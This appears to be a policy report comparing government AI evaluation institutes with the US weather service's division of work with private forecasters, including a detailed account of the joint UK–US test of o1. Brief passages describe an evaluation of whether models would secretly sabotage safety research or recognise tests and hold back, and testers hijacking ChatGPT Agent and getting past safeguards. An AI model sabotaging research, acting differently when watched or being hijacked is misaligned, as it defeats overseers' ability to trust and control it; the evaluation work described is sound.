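# Public AI evaluation institutes and the risk of becoming irrelevant to private capability

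## What public AI evaluation institutes do and how they could lose their purpose

A public AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests artificial intelligence models and reports on their abilities and risks. It works mainly on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, nearly all of which come from a few private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies also test their own models and describe the results in a system card, a document they publish with a major release. To find out whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, a government can rely on the developer's account or employ people who can check it.

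Several governments have chosen to check AI models themselves, but this is difficult because the companies control the models and have far more computing power and many of the best specialists.

### Origins and the international network

The British and US governments announced the first institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other laboratories, which, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, helped build trust with the companies. Originally the AI Safety Institute, it became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has, by its own count, more than 100 technical staff. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It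 began as the US AI Safety Institute ("US AISI" in older documents) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST had renamed it CAISSI by late 2026, but this report uses CAISI because that name appears on much of its published work.

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union belong to a network of such bodies, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego a year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. The British government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The network and its two founding institutes have now dropped "safety" from their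 names, though the Australian, Canadian and Singaporean members keep it.

The network has no authority over any developer. Its members compare methods, and in July 2026 they finished their first guidance for testers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers choosing a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), keeping results comparable between testers, drawing out a model's full ability, and logging and debugging the runs. France's institute added a paper on testing when time and staff are short, which advises settling first which decision the test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. This advice is good but harder to follow than it sounds, because an institute often has no particular decision-maker waiting for the results.

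Members also have national aims. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Closer cooperation tends to happen through agreements between two countries, such as the one in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026), under which the two institutes share findings and may exchange staff.

### One evaluation from start to finish

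Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its developer releases it. This part of the institutes' work depends most on the developer, because nobody else has the model. The British and American institutes documented in detail their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Although o1 is weak compared with today's frontier models, the main stages of the test still apply.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that the two companies signed voluntary agreements with the US institute in August 2024. No law obliged OpenAI to hand over an unreleased model. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has since extended the arrangement to five developers and run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

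The two sides then agree on the form of access, which determines much of what a tester can learn. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google helped to fund, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends the model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the trained parameters.

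Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a tester who has only the finished product may not be able to tell whether a model is unable to help with a weapon or is refusing to. The remedy is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists this among the institute's needs, along with the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further on chosen tasks, regular talks with the developer's engineers, and the developer's own test results. For o1, the institutes received an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one.

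The institutes have since gained deeper access, at least for testing safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that AISI received models with certain guardrails removed, the company's internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes comparable material given to both institutes, including scores from the company's filters as testers tried to get past them. Access still varies by company. When AISI tested four models for signs of sabotage, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

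Developers may give evaluators too little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate dimension, alongside access to the model and information about it. It notes that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. That is too short to complete even the lightest tier of testing in the timetable UK AISI had set out a year earlier. That tier is fully automated and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. The standard tier, in which experts also probe the model by hand, takes one to two weeks of testing, and the deepest tier takes several weeks.

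Because time is short, AISI does most of the work before the model arrives. Staff write the tests, have them reviewed, and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, with gaps for the results. They also give each company and each test a code name to limit who knows that AISI has access to an unreleased model.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. Because a model may behave well only when it knows it is being tested, they built a simulated workplace and checked how realistic it was. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the simulation and one from real work by AISI staff, and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent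 for guessing, but models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. The team found no sabotage, but warned that a model might hold back until it was confident nobody would catch it.

With o1 the testing itself went in rounds, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe in their technical report:

1. Staff tried draft tests on a small development set of tasks and read the results for faults that made the model look weaker than it was.
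2. They corrected the instructions and the test environment.
3. They ran the full set.
4. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set and worked on those.
5. They ran everything again, reviewed the results and wrote them up.

The testers' version of the model often made errors when using software tools, so they added simple mechanisms to help it recover. Without these, they would have mistaken its trouble with tools for a lack of ability. They still warned that users with more time would probably get better results from the model.

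In the hacking tests, o1 worked as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, and o1 replied with a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result, and o1 continued issuing commands until it solved the problem or ran out of turns. The American team used Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking puzzles, and gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle. o1 solved 45 percent of the puzzles at least once, and the best of the older models solved 35 percent.

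The institutes estimated how far a score might move with a different draw of tasks by computing the standard error, which they defined as the standard deviation across tasks divided by the square root of N − 1, where N is the number of tasks. For a score of 45 percent on 40 tasks that each end in success or failure, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points, which is most of o1's 10-point lead. The lead is more believable because o1 solved every puzzle that any comparison model had solved, and three more in cryptography, according to NIST's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

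The British team ran 47 challenges, 32 of which it had written and kept private so that no developer could have trained a model on them. On the easier challenges, at the level of a technical non-expert, o1 scored 79 percent and the best older model scored 90. At the next level up, the technical report lists both models at 46 percent, while the summary lists o1 at 36. Either way, British and American testers ranked the same model rather differently on the same ability, which is a reason to have more than one tester.

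Both institutes gave OpenAI their first findings before the release, but the published record does not show what OpenAI did with them. Later collaborations are better documented. Between May and August 2025, AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI repaired its filters and settings in response. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them that a simple patch would not have blocked. These accounts come from the companies, which had a strong incentive to choose flattering examples, but they are specific about the failures.

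The institutes' last step was to publish their report, which they did on December 18, 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released o1. In its system card for the model, OpenAI mentioned that the two institutes had run tests but said the card did not include them. Until the report came out, the public had the model and the company's findings but not the governments'. AISI withheld its biology results altogether. The report also included a disclaimer that nobody should read the results as an indication that o1 was safe or fit for release.

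By September 2026, one institute's findings could appear on the day a model was released, but in the company's own document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on AISI's tests of how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. It includes AISI's caveat that limited time restricted the depth of its analysis and that it had not finished testing the model as an agent.

### Irrelevance and pass-through

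An institute can become irrelevant, and so lose its purpose, even if it is entirely honest and independent. This happens when its results come out too late to inform decisions, its tests are too weak to find anything the developer missed, or the people with power to act don't read its results. The thirteen-day delay in December 2024 was a mild case of lateness because OpenAI had the findings in time, even if the public did not.

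An institute can also become a pass-through, meaning that its published findings rest on a company's own tests or claims, and it runs no check of its own that could contradict them. A reader who already has the company's system card learns nothing more from these findings, and may trust the company's claims too much because they now seem to have two sources. The institute may still look successful from outside, because it publishes promptly, has excellent relations with the laboratories, and ministers quote it.

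An institute can work closely with a company without merely repeating its findings. AISI asks developers for their internal results to calibrate its own, which is sensible as long as it also runs its own tests. An institute's work must be able to produce results unfavorable to the company, and sometimes it plainly has. In July 2025 CAISI staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and a body that only read OpenAI's documents would have stopped there. But when they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, they could take over the session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

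Reducing one of these dangers can also increase the other. A tester who refuses company help will often be slow and see little of the model, while one who has only five days will be tempted to fill the gaps with the developer's figures.

The best-known case of a public body relying on a company to check itself comes from aviation. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while staying on the manufacturer's payroll. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's September 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found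 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency. The FAA had full legal power to refuse the aircraft, but its only sources of information on this point were Boeing employees.

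AI institutes do not certify anything, and UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for certification. This lowers the stakes of any single report, but a government that plans its cyber defences around a second-hand finding is still exposed in the same way.

### Why compare them with weather services

National weather services have faced a similar problem for much longer. They are public scientific bodies in a field where companies also sell forecasts, hire meteorologists and, in recent years, build AI models that compete with the public ones, so they have had to work out which parts of the job to keep.

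Weather forecasting starts with measurements of temperature, pressure, humidity and wind from satellites, balloons, radar, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These leave large gaps, so a weather centre combines them with its previous short-range forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. A computer model then projects that estimate forward in time. Traditional models solve the equations of physics in steps of a few minutes, while newer AI models have learned from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another. Small errors at the start grow quickly, so centres run a model many times from slightly different starting points and use the spread of outcomes to measure uncertainty. Finally, a forecaster or a program turns the output into a product, such as a storm warning for a port or a forecast of tomorrow's rain for one town, which anyone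 can check against the actual weather a day later.

A public body can do all of this itself or hand some of it to companies, and the same is true of testing AI. Unlike the atmosphere, an AI model has an owner who can refuse access to it. But the same five questions apply to weather services and AI institutes, and the answers largely determine whether a public body is useful, irrelevant, or a pass-through.

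1. Who designs the tests? In the o1 evaluation the Americans took a public set of puzzles and the British wrote most of their own. A developer's in-house tests would have been another option.
2. Who employs the experts? For o1 CAISI borrowed specialists from the National Security Agency, among others. On the 737 MAX, Boeing paid the people who did much of the checking.
3. Who controls access? This covers the version of the model, the safeguards that stay on, the documents that come with it, and the number of days.
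4. Who decides on publication? The institute, the developer and the security services may all have a view on what comes out and when, and in whose document.
5. Who must act on the result? It might be a regulator, a government department that buys the model, the developer, or nobody.

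## How the US weather service and private forecasters divided the work

Until the Second World War, weather forecasting in the United States was almost entirely a government job. The Smithsonian Institution supplied instruments to telegraph stations and created a large network of observers in 1849. The Army's Signal Corps issued daily maps and forecasts from the 1870s, and in 1890 Congress created a civilian Weather Bureau to handle forecasts, storm warnings and river gauges. The bureau became the National Weather Service in 1970 and is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a branch of the Department of Commerce that also runs the country's weather satellites.

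The National Research Council's *Fair Weather* (2003) attributes the rapid growth of private forecasting after the Second World War to the return of Air Force and Navy meteorologists. Before then, the major airlines were the only significant private employers of forecasters. Some government offices were doing the same work as private forecasters for free, and in 1948 the Weather Bureau told its staff to stop providing "individualized services" and to send anyone who asked for them to the American Meteorological Society, the main professional body, which would pass the request to a consultant. Five years later, a government committee found that several offices were still competing with private meteorologists. It recommended a special panel to review the firms' complaints, but the Department of Commerce never set one up.

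### The 1991 promise not to compete

From the early 1980s, Congress pressed federal agencies to hand work over to business. It considered privatising the weather satellites but banned their sale in 1984. Committees regularly told the weather service in their reports to stop competing with companies. In January 1991 the service published a full settlement of how it and the companies would divide the work, which it had written with the privatisation branch of the White House budget office.

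Under the National Weather Service's *1991 Policy Statement on the Weather Service/Private Sector Roles*, the service kept the work that everyone else depended on: collecting and exchanging data, running the large computer models, issuing warnings and publishing general forecasts. Firms would turn this material into products for particular customers and sell software, displays and graphics. Government forecasters would mostly stay off radio and television unless the public had to act urgently. A firm that found a local office providing specialised services could complain to the head of the weather service, who had to investigate and report back.

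The service also promised not to compete "when a service is currently provided or can be provided by commercial enterprises", unless a law required it to. One respondent to the consultation had asked it only to keep out of areas where private services were available. The words "can be" went much further, because they required the service to give up more work as firms became more capable, even if no firm was selling a replacement. An AI institute that accepted the same clause would have to drop every test that a developer could run for itself.

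For a few years the service did give up some of its work. In 1995 Congress told it to stop making specialised forecasts for farmers and to drop some of its fire-weather work. That July the National Weather Service (1995) announced that it was transferring four programmes to private meteorologists, and its director, Elbert Friday, said he was confident that they would manage. In 1996 the service told its offices to stop making forecasts for particular events.

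In the late 1990s, the firms' trade association lobbied Congress to write the promise into law but failed. The weather service then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine the whole arrangement.

### Replacing the boundary with a process

The council concluded that nobody could draw a lasting boundary between public and private work. *Improving the Effectiveness of the Weather Enterprise*, the recommendations chapter of *Fair Weather*, pointed out that private companies could by then do much of what the service legitimately did, so the fact that a company could do something was a poor reason for the government to stop doing it. Companies also leave many possible products unmade because other projects are more profitable, and if the service withdrew from those areas too, the public would not get those products at all.

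The 1991 promise also raised a legal problem. The 1890 law required the government to forecast the weather, and the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 required agencies to give the public timely and equitable access to their information. Because an agency policy cannot override a statute, the council found in its chapter on law and economics, *Legal, Social, Policy, and Economic Framework*, that the service could not lawfully stop providing forecasts just because a company wanted to sell them. But many firms saw the promise as a contract, and some treated new government products as a breach of it.

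One of these quarrels was over the ultraviolet index, a forecast of how strong the sun will be. A commercial forecaster complained to the National Research Council that the service had rushed to build, at the taxpayer's expense, an index that private industry already had. After meetings with the industry, the service limited itself to a noon value for about 50 cities. In its reply, which National Academies Press published with the complaint, the service argued that the index served public health and that it gave companies the underlying numbers so they could make their own graphics. The council thought the 1991 policy had failed, roughly because both sides could defend their position under it.

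The council recommended a policy that set out how to make such decisions, with an independent advisory committee drawn from government, business and universities, and regular meetings on neutral ground. It expected some conflict to continue, and argued that some duplication was necessary because a public forecast and a forecast for one paying customer serve different purposes.

NOAA published a draft of its new policy in January 2004, received 1,473 comments, and adopted the final version that December. The *Policy on Partnerships in the Provision of Environmental Information* dropped the promise not to compete. It requires NOAA to give notice before starting, changing or ending a significant product, listen to anyone affected, treat similar users alike, and give "due consideration" to what companies can do. Firms can complain, and NOAA reviews the policy every five years.

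Companies were unhappy with this, so in 2005 NOAA proposed friendlier wording about the private sector. Of the 139 comments it received, 119 opposed restricting or privatising its services. The version it signed in January 2006 includes a sentence in favour of "cooperation, not competition" with private and academic bodies, but still leaves NOAA free to do anything its mission requires.

For companies, the process has an obvious weakness because NOAA judges complaints against itself. Two industry groups asked for the standing advisory committee that the council had recommended, but NOAA signalled only that it was willing to consider one. Still, the new policy fixed the old one's worst fault, which was that the service had to shrink whenever the industry learned to do something new.

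### Who pays for the data

Taxpayers fund the observations and the main computer models, the weather service gives the results away, and companies earn money by adapting them for specific customers. A firm might sell snow forecasts to a ski resort, or hourly updates on a hurricane's landfall to a power plant.

The council's economic case for this is that weather data is expensive to collect but costs almost nothing to send to one more user over the internet. In the 2003 financial year, the weather service had a budget of $88 million for collecting the data, not including NOAA's satellites. A company that owned the instruments would have to charge well above the cost of delivery to recover its investment, which would turn away people who could have used the data at almost no extra cost. It would probably also be a monopoly, since few investors would pay for a second national network.

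The council also called weather information a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and that nobody is excluded. The first part is true, but the second is a choice, since governments can put data behind a password and charge for it, as many in Europe did. The cost argument holds even if people can be excluded.

Tailored products are different because customers will pay for them and several firms can compete. *Bad Weather?* (Klein and Pielke, 2002) cites estimates that US commercial meteorology earned $200 million in 1990 and $500 million in 1999, growth of nearly 11 percent a year. By 2005 it was a billion-dollar industry, according to ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005), while the weather service had cost taxpayers $782 million in 2004. The revenue estimates depend on which companies are counted, but private revenue had clearly reached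 the same order of magnitude as public spending.

Many European governments, by contrast, expected their weather services to recover some of their costs by selling data. US companies could obtain European observations cheaply through the US weather service and then undersell a national agency in its own country, so some governments began to withhold data. In 1995 the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, adopted a compromise under which members must share a basic set of data freely but may restrict commercial use of the rest.

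Peter Weiss, an official at the US weather service, compared the two systems in *Borders in Cyberspace* (2002). He put the revenue of commercial weather firms at $400 million to $700 million a year in the United States and $30 million to $50 million in Europe, although the two economies were similar in size. Weiss concluded that high prices for data had stunted the European industry, and that governments would gain more from taxing a larger industry than from selling it data.

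The gap is so wide that errors in the estimates hardly matter, but data prices may not explain all of it. American firms also had one language, one national market, large energy and commodity exchanges, and frequent severe weather. Weiss worked for the agency whose policy his paper supported, and *Fair Weather* cited that paper when making the same argument, so the two are not independent evidence. A comparison of one country before and after it stopped charging for data would be more convincing.

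Europe has since moved towards the American model. Germany changed its law in 2017 so that its weather service could release most data free, and a 2019 European Union directive listed weather data among the most valuable kinds of public information, which governments should generally give away. France was slower. In the Los Angeles Times' *Project 2025 plan calls for demolition of NOAA and National Weather Service* (2024), Robert Rohde, chief scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, said France had only recently committed to opening more of its archives. In October 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has the support of several dozen countries and runs one of the best global models, opened its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts to commercial use, though it still charges for delivering large volumes.

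### Attempts to move the boundary

In April 2005, four months after NOAA dropped the promise not to compete, Senator Rick Santorum introduced a bill to restore it by law. Santorum was a Republican from Pennsylvania, where at least 14 commercial weather companies were based, including AccuWeather, one of the largest.

The *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005* would have barred the Secretary of Commerce from providing anything that "is or could be provided by the private sector". It made exceptions for severe weather warnings, international aviation agreements, and cases in which the Secretary decided that companies were unwilling or unable to provide it. The bill listed "core forecast information" among the weather service's duties but did not exempt it from the ban. Read literally, the bill would have let the government publish an ordinary forecast only if the Secretary first found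 that no company would or could.

The bill would have required the service to release its data in real time through portals designed for companies, and by any other means the Secretary chose. The service's public website, which then received about 5 million hits a day, would have depended on the Secretary's decision. The bill would also have prohibited staff from adding comments that might move a market to a published forecast, except through another formal release. A government forecaster could have broken the law by telling a radio host how much confidence to place in a snowfall forecast. The bill would also have repealed the part of the 1890 law that put the government in charge of forecasting.

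The companies had a better case than this drafting suggests. Santorum told the Senate that a business struggles to attract advertisers, subscribers and investors when the government offers similar products free. John Toohey Morales, president of the National Council of Industrial Meteorologists, said in Route Fifty's *NOAA updates policy on weather info dissemination* (2004) that a company will hesitate to build an expensive consumer service if an agency might copy it. Barry Myers, then AccuWeather's executive vice president, asked in Nextgov's *Santorum* (2005) why a utility company that needs special weather information should get it for nothing. His question is fair, because a free forecast for a power company is a subsidy from taxpayers, and the company can afford to pay.

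Myers also argued that the extra work distracted the service from warnings. In the Soundings article *Proponents say the National Weather Service shouldn’t be competing with private sector*, he alleged that some reports during a New York blizzard in January 2005 arrived up to 12 hours late, and that the National Hurricane Center held back reports for 15 minutes as Hurricane Charley strengthened. These would be serious failures, but neither would show that specialised forecasts caused the delay. When asked which current services the bill would stop, Myers said he did not know. He had given $2,750 to Santorum's campaigns, but doubted that such small sums had any influence.

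Opponents' main complaint was that people would have to pay twice, once in taxes and again to a company. Phil Boyer, head of an association of aircraft owners and pilots, told ABC News that he checked the service's website before flying his Cessna and that weather contributed to 40 percent of fatalities. The council had already made probably the strongest argument against the bill. Forecasters have to make forecasts all the time to decide whether a storm needs a warning, so the public has already paid for the forecasts and withholding them saves almost nothing.

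Some people in private forecasting also objected. Jeff Masters, who co-founded the forecasting website Weather Underground, warned in *Update on the National Weather Service Duties Act of 2005* (2005) that the bill could make ordinary public forecasts illegal. The bill never got out of committee.

In October 2017, President Trump nominated Myers, by then AccuWeather's chief executive, to run NOAA. AIP's *NOAA Nominee Barry Myers Embraces Science at Confirmation Hearing* (2017) describes how Democratic senators asked him about the 2005 bill and about his family's company, which both relied on NOAA and competed with it. Myers promised to sell his stake and not to discuss NOAA with his brothers, who had founded the company with him. He denied ever wanting to keep forecasts from the public and said that all of the service's data should be free and open.

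This was consistent with what Myers told Nextgov in 2005, that he had no objection to the service putting its information on the internet. But he had supported a bill that would have let a single official take that information down. The Senate's commerce committee approved his nomination three times on party-line votes, but the full Senate never voted on it. Myers left AccuWeather and sold his interest in 2019, then withdrew from consideration that November because of cancer, according to Hotakainen (2019), in *Trump’s embattled nominee withdraws, cites health woes*.

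The next proposal, Project 2025, went much further than the firms had. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, assembled it as a set of policies for a future Republican president. Its section on NOAA called for the government to break up the agency, and for the weather service to focus on gathering data and "fully commercialize its forecasting operations". Blum and Sellers reproduce the section with commentary in *Project 2025 — National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration — Annotated*. Thomas Gilman, a former Commerce Department official, wrote the section. He argued that companies could probably do NOAA's work better and more cheaply, and cited studies in which private forecasts beat the service's. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, checked the reference and found only an AccuWeather press release, which did not address the service's accuracy.

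AccuWeather itself rejected the plan. Its chief executive, Steven R. Smith, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had never suggested commercialising the weather service and did not want to take over all weather information. NOAA was one of AccuWeather's 190 data sources. If the government sold its data, AccuWeather would have to pay for something it had been getting free, and if the government stopped forecasting, the company would lose a partner that issues the official warnings. Even when the firms wanted to keep the public service out of their markets in 2005, they still wanted it to exist.

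### Why warnings stayed public

Even Santorum's bill left severe weather warnings to the government. The 1991 policy had called the weather service the "single 'official' voice" on threats to life, on the grounds that competing warnings would confuse people. One respondent worried that this would restrict private forecasters' freedom of speech. The service answered that companies could comment on its warnings as long as the public could tell the comments from the official warnings.

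Another reason is that if companies sold warnings, some people in a tornado's path would not have bought them. Gurley (2025), in *The American Prospect*, describes how the weather office in Paducah, Kentucky, set up a telephone tree so that the Amish and other people living off the grid could hear forecasts and speak to a meteorologist. A company would probably struggle to find anyone to pay for such a service.

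Private forecasters also have commercial reasons to be bold that government forecasters lack, such as winning customers by being first. *Science or spectacle?* (Gloninger, 2025), an opinion piece by a former television meteorologist, describes how AccuWeather announced in early September 2025 that an Atlantic disturbance could soon become Tropical Storm Gabrielle and hit the Leeward Islands as a Category 2 hurricane. The National Hurricane Center saw the odds falling and waited. Two weeks later it gave the name to a storm that reached Category 4 but stayed over open water. One bad forecast does not show that companies are less accurate, and Gloninger concedes that every forecaster gets some wrong.

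Gurley suggests that companies leave warnings to the government partly because they fear lawsuits. The law gives this explanation some support, but less than one might expect.

The law that allows people to sue the federal government makes exceptions for official judgement calls and for misrepresentation, and Klein and Pielke found that these would probably cover most claims over a forecast. In the 1986 case *Brown v. United States*, a fisherman had died in a storm that the weather service failed to predict. The court did not hold the service liable, even though the service had known that one of its buoys was faulty. But this protection is not complete. Baum's *Legal Implications of Forecasting* describes a 1970s case in which a court ruled that air traffic controllers owed pilots accurate and complete weather information, because pilots must follow controllers' directions and cannot get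 the information for themselves.

Companies have no such immunity, but broadcasters have been fairly safe from lawsuits too. In *Brandt v. Weather Channel, Inc.* (1999), the family of a drowned man sued the cable network because the forecast he watched before a fishing trip had not included bad weather. The federal court in southern Florida dismissed the case before trial. The judge reasoned that if the network owed a duty to every viewer, farmers could sue over their crops, builders over wet concrete, and commuters over traffic reports. The judge also reasoned that such a duty would inhibit free speech, and that the man had no contract with the network.

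Paying customers are in a stronger position because they have contracts. Baum mentions a company that a court held liable for failing to supply the forecasts and warnings it had promised. A client might also sue a forecaster for carelessness, although Klein and Pielke found no published ruling on such a claim. They advised firms to buy insurance and keep records of their forecasts' accuracy. The National Research Council looked at the same risks and decided that liability was no barrier to private forecasting. So the better explanation for why companies leave public warnings to the weather service is that everyone needs them but not everyone would pay for them, though the risk of lawsuits may also make companies happier with this arrangement.

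Free public forecasts also limit the harm that a private forecaster can do. In another case that Klein and Pielke describe, orange juice traders accused the forecasting firm Freese-Notis of falsely predicting a frost to move the market. The court rejected the claim, in part because the firm could not have caused such a scare by itself. The traders acknowledged that the government's computer forecasts, which anyone could see, were what moved prices.

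### Buying observations and losing staff

Private companies now also supply some data to the government. In 2020 NOAA began buying satellite measurements from two companies, Spire and GeoOptics, for routine use in its forecasts. Their small satellites record how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites, which reveals temperature and humidity at different heights. So Project 2025's complaint that NOAA did not use commercial partnerships as other agencies do was at least partly out of date.

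Buying data can be cheaper than launching another satellite, but the contract's terms on sharing matter as much as the price. The council warned in 2003 that companies usually restrict how others may use their data. A measurement that NOAA can use but cannot pass on is worth less to universities, foreign weather services and rival firms, all of which help to find errors in forecasts. The agency also needs enough instruments of its own, and enough people who know how to use them, to check the data it buys.

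Gurley reports that after the government cut the weather service in 2025, it lost more than 550 people to layoffs and early retirement within months, as many as had left in the previous 15 years. Nearly a quarter of its 122 local offices, including those in Houston and Tampa, had no chief meteorologist. The service launched fewer weather balloons, stopped work on a new website for mobile phones, and temporarily suspended alerts in Spanish and other languages. Five of its former directors warned in an open letter that understaffed offices could lead to needless deaths.

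Weather balloons carry instruments into the stratosphere and measure the energy available for thunderstorms, often better than satellites and ground stations do. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, told Gurley that cutting launches saved little money and that the harm to forecasts far outweighed the savings. The cuts also hurt private forecasters, because their products start from the same observations. David Stensrud, a meteorologist at Penn State, thought a company could take over only if the government gave it everything NOAA owns, and that even then the change would take years.

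In August 2025 the government partly reversed course. It exempted the weather service from a federal hiring freeze and allowed it to recruit up to 450 meteorologists, hydrologists and radar technicians, about four-fifths of the number it had lost.

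## Private AI weather models trained on public data

Until 2022, private forecasters mostly adapted the output of government models. No company had a global model as accurate as the European Centre's, which needs a supercomputer and a large scientific staff. Then Huawei, Google and other technology companies published AI models that matched or beat it on standard tests and ran in minutes. By 2025 a Google model was predicting hurricane paths more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. But the companies still need public data at almost every stage, and public scientists do much of the checking.

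### Learning from a reconstruction of past weather

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather. Weather centres have decades of daily atmospheric estimates, but the old ones are cruder because the computer models were cruder. To make a reanalysis, a centre runs one modern forecasting model through the whole period and corrects it every few hours with measurements from the time. This produces a complete set of maps, with values even for stretches of ocean where nobody was measuring.

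AI weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a dataset that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces for the European Union. It covers every hour since 1940, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart and 137 levels of altitude, and anyone can download it free. Where measurements are sparse, its values come mostly from the physics in the forecasting model used to produce it. AI models such as Google's therefore learn from data that contains a great deal of physics. Michigan Public (2025) describes them as knowing nothing about physics, which is true only of the equations they use.

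In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and often a few hours earlier as well, and predicts the state some hours later. Software compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network's millions of parameters to reduce the error. After many repetitions across decades of weather, the network can make a useful prediction for a day outside its training data. For a longer forecast, it uses each prediction as input for the next, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 predictions.

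Training a model to minimise average error favours cautious predictions. If a storm might turn either left or right, the prediction with the smallest average error is a weak storm in the middle, which matches neither outcome. Google DeepMind's GenCast avoids this by starting from random noise and removing it in stages until one plausible state of the atmosphere remains. Each run gives a different but realistic forecast, and a set of many runs is called an ensemble. GenCast's successor, FGN, varies its forecasts by making small random changes inside the network instead.

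### One hurricane forecast from sensor to warning

Suppose a tropical storm is forming south of Jamaica. A private firm's forecast of the storm's path goes through seven stages, and the firm depends on public bodies in five of them.

1. Public agencies take most of the measurements. For a hurricane, US government aircraft also fly into the storm and drop instruments.
2. The European Centre or NOAA turns the measurements into an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. The firm needs a fresh estimate for every forecast. It cannot use ERA5 for this, because ERA5 runs about five days late.
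3. The firm loads the estimate into its network. The network belongs to the firm, but it learned from ERA5. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Google's hurricane model also learned from 45 years of tropical cyclone records, which public weather agencies compile.
4. The network steps the atmosphere forward on the firm's own computers. This takes minutes and needs no public help.
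5. Other software finds the storm in the output and records its path and strongest winds. The firm then publishes the result or sends it to customers.
6. The Hurricane Center weighs this forecast against others and issues the official forecast and any warnings, which the firm has no authority to do.
7. After the storm, Hurricane Center staff reconstruct where it went and how strong it was, and score every forecast. Their reconstruction also becomes training data for the next model.

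The fourth stage is fast, but its accuracy depends on the second. *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* (2023) describes case studies in which Huawei's model worked with estimates from several weather centres but produced better forecasts from better estimates. The 2025 cuts to American balloon launches could therefore hurt private AI models too. The European Centre and a team led from Cambridge have each built experimental neural networks that forecast directly from raw measurements. This approach would remove the second stage but not the first.

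This dependence gives public bodies less power over the firms than one might expect. Public bodies give the data away, for the good economic reasons that have shaped American policy since the 1990s, so a firm could keep using the data even if it refused to let anyone test its model.

### The first results

*Pangu-Weather*, a paper by scientists at the Chinese technology company Huawei, appeared in November 2022. They trained their model on 39 years of ERA5 and tested it on 2018, a year they had kept out of the training data. The paper's standard measure of large-scale weather is the height at which air pressure falls to about half its surface value. The model's five-day forecasts of this height had about 11 percent less error than those of the European Centre's main physics-based model. The team also used the model to track 88 tropical cyclones from 2018. Its forecasts of their positions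 were off by an average of 120 kilometres at three days and 196 at five, compared with 162 and 272 for the European Centre's forecasts.

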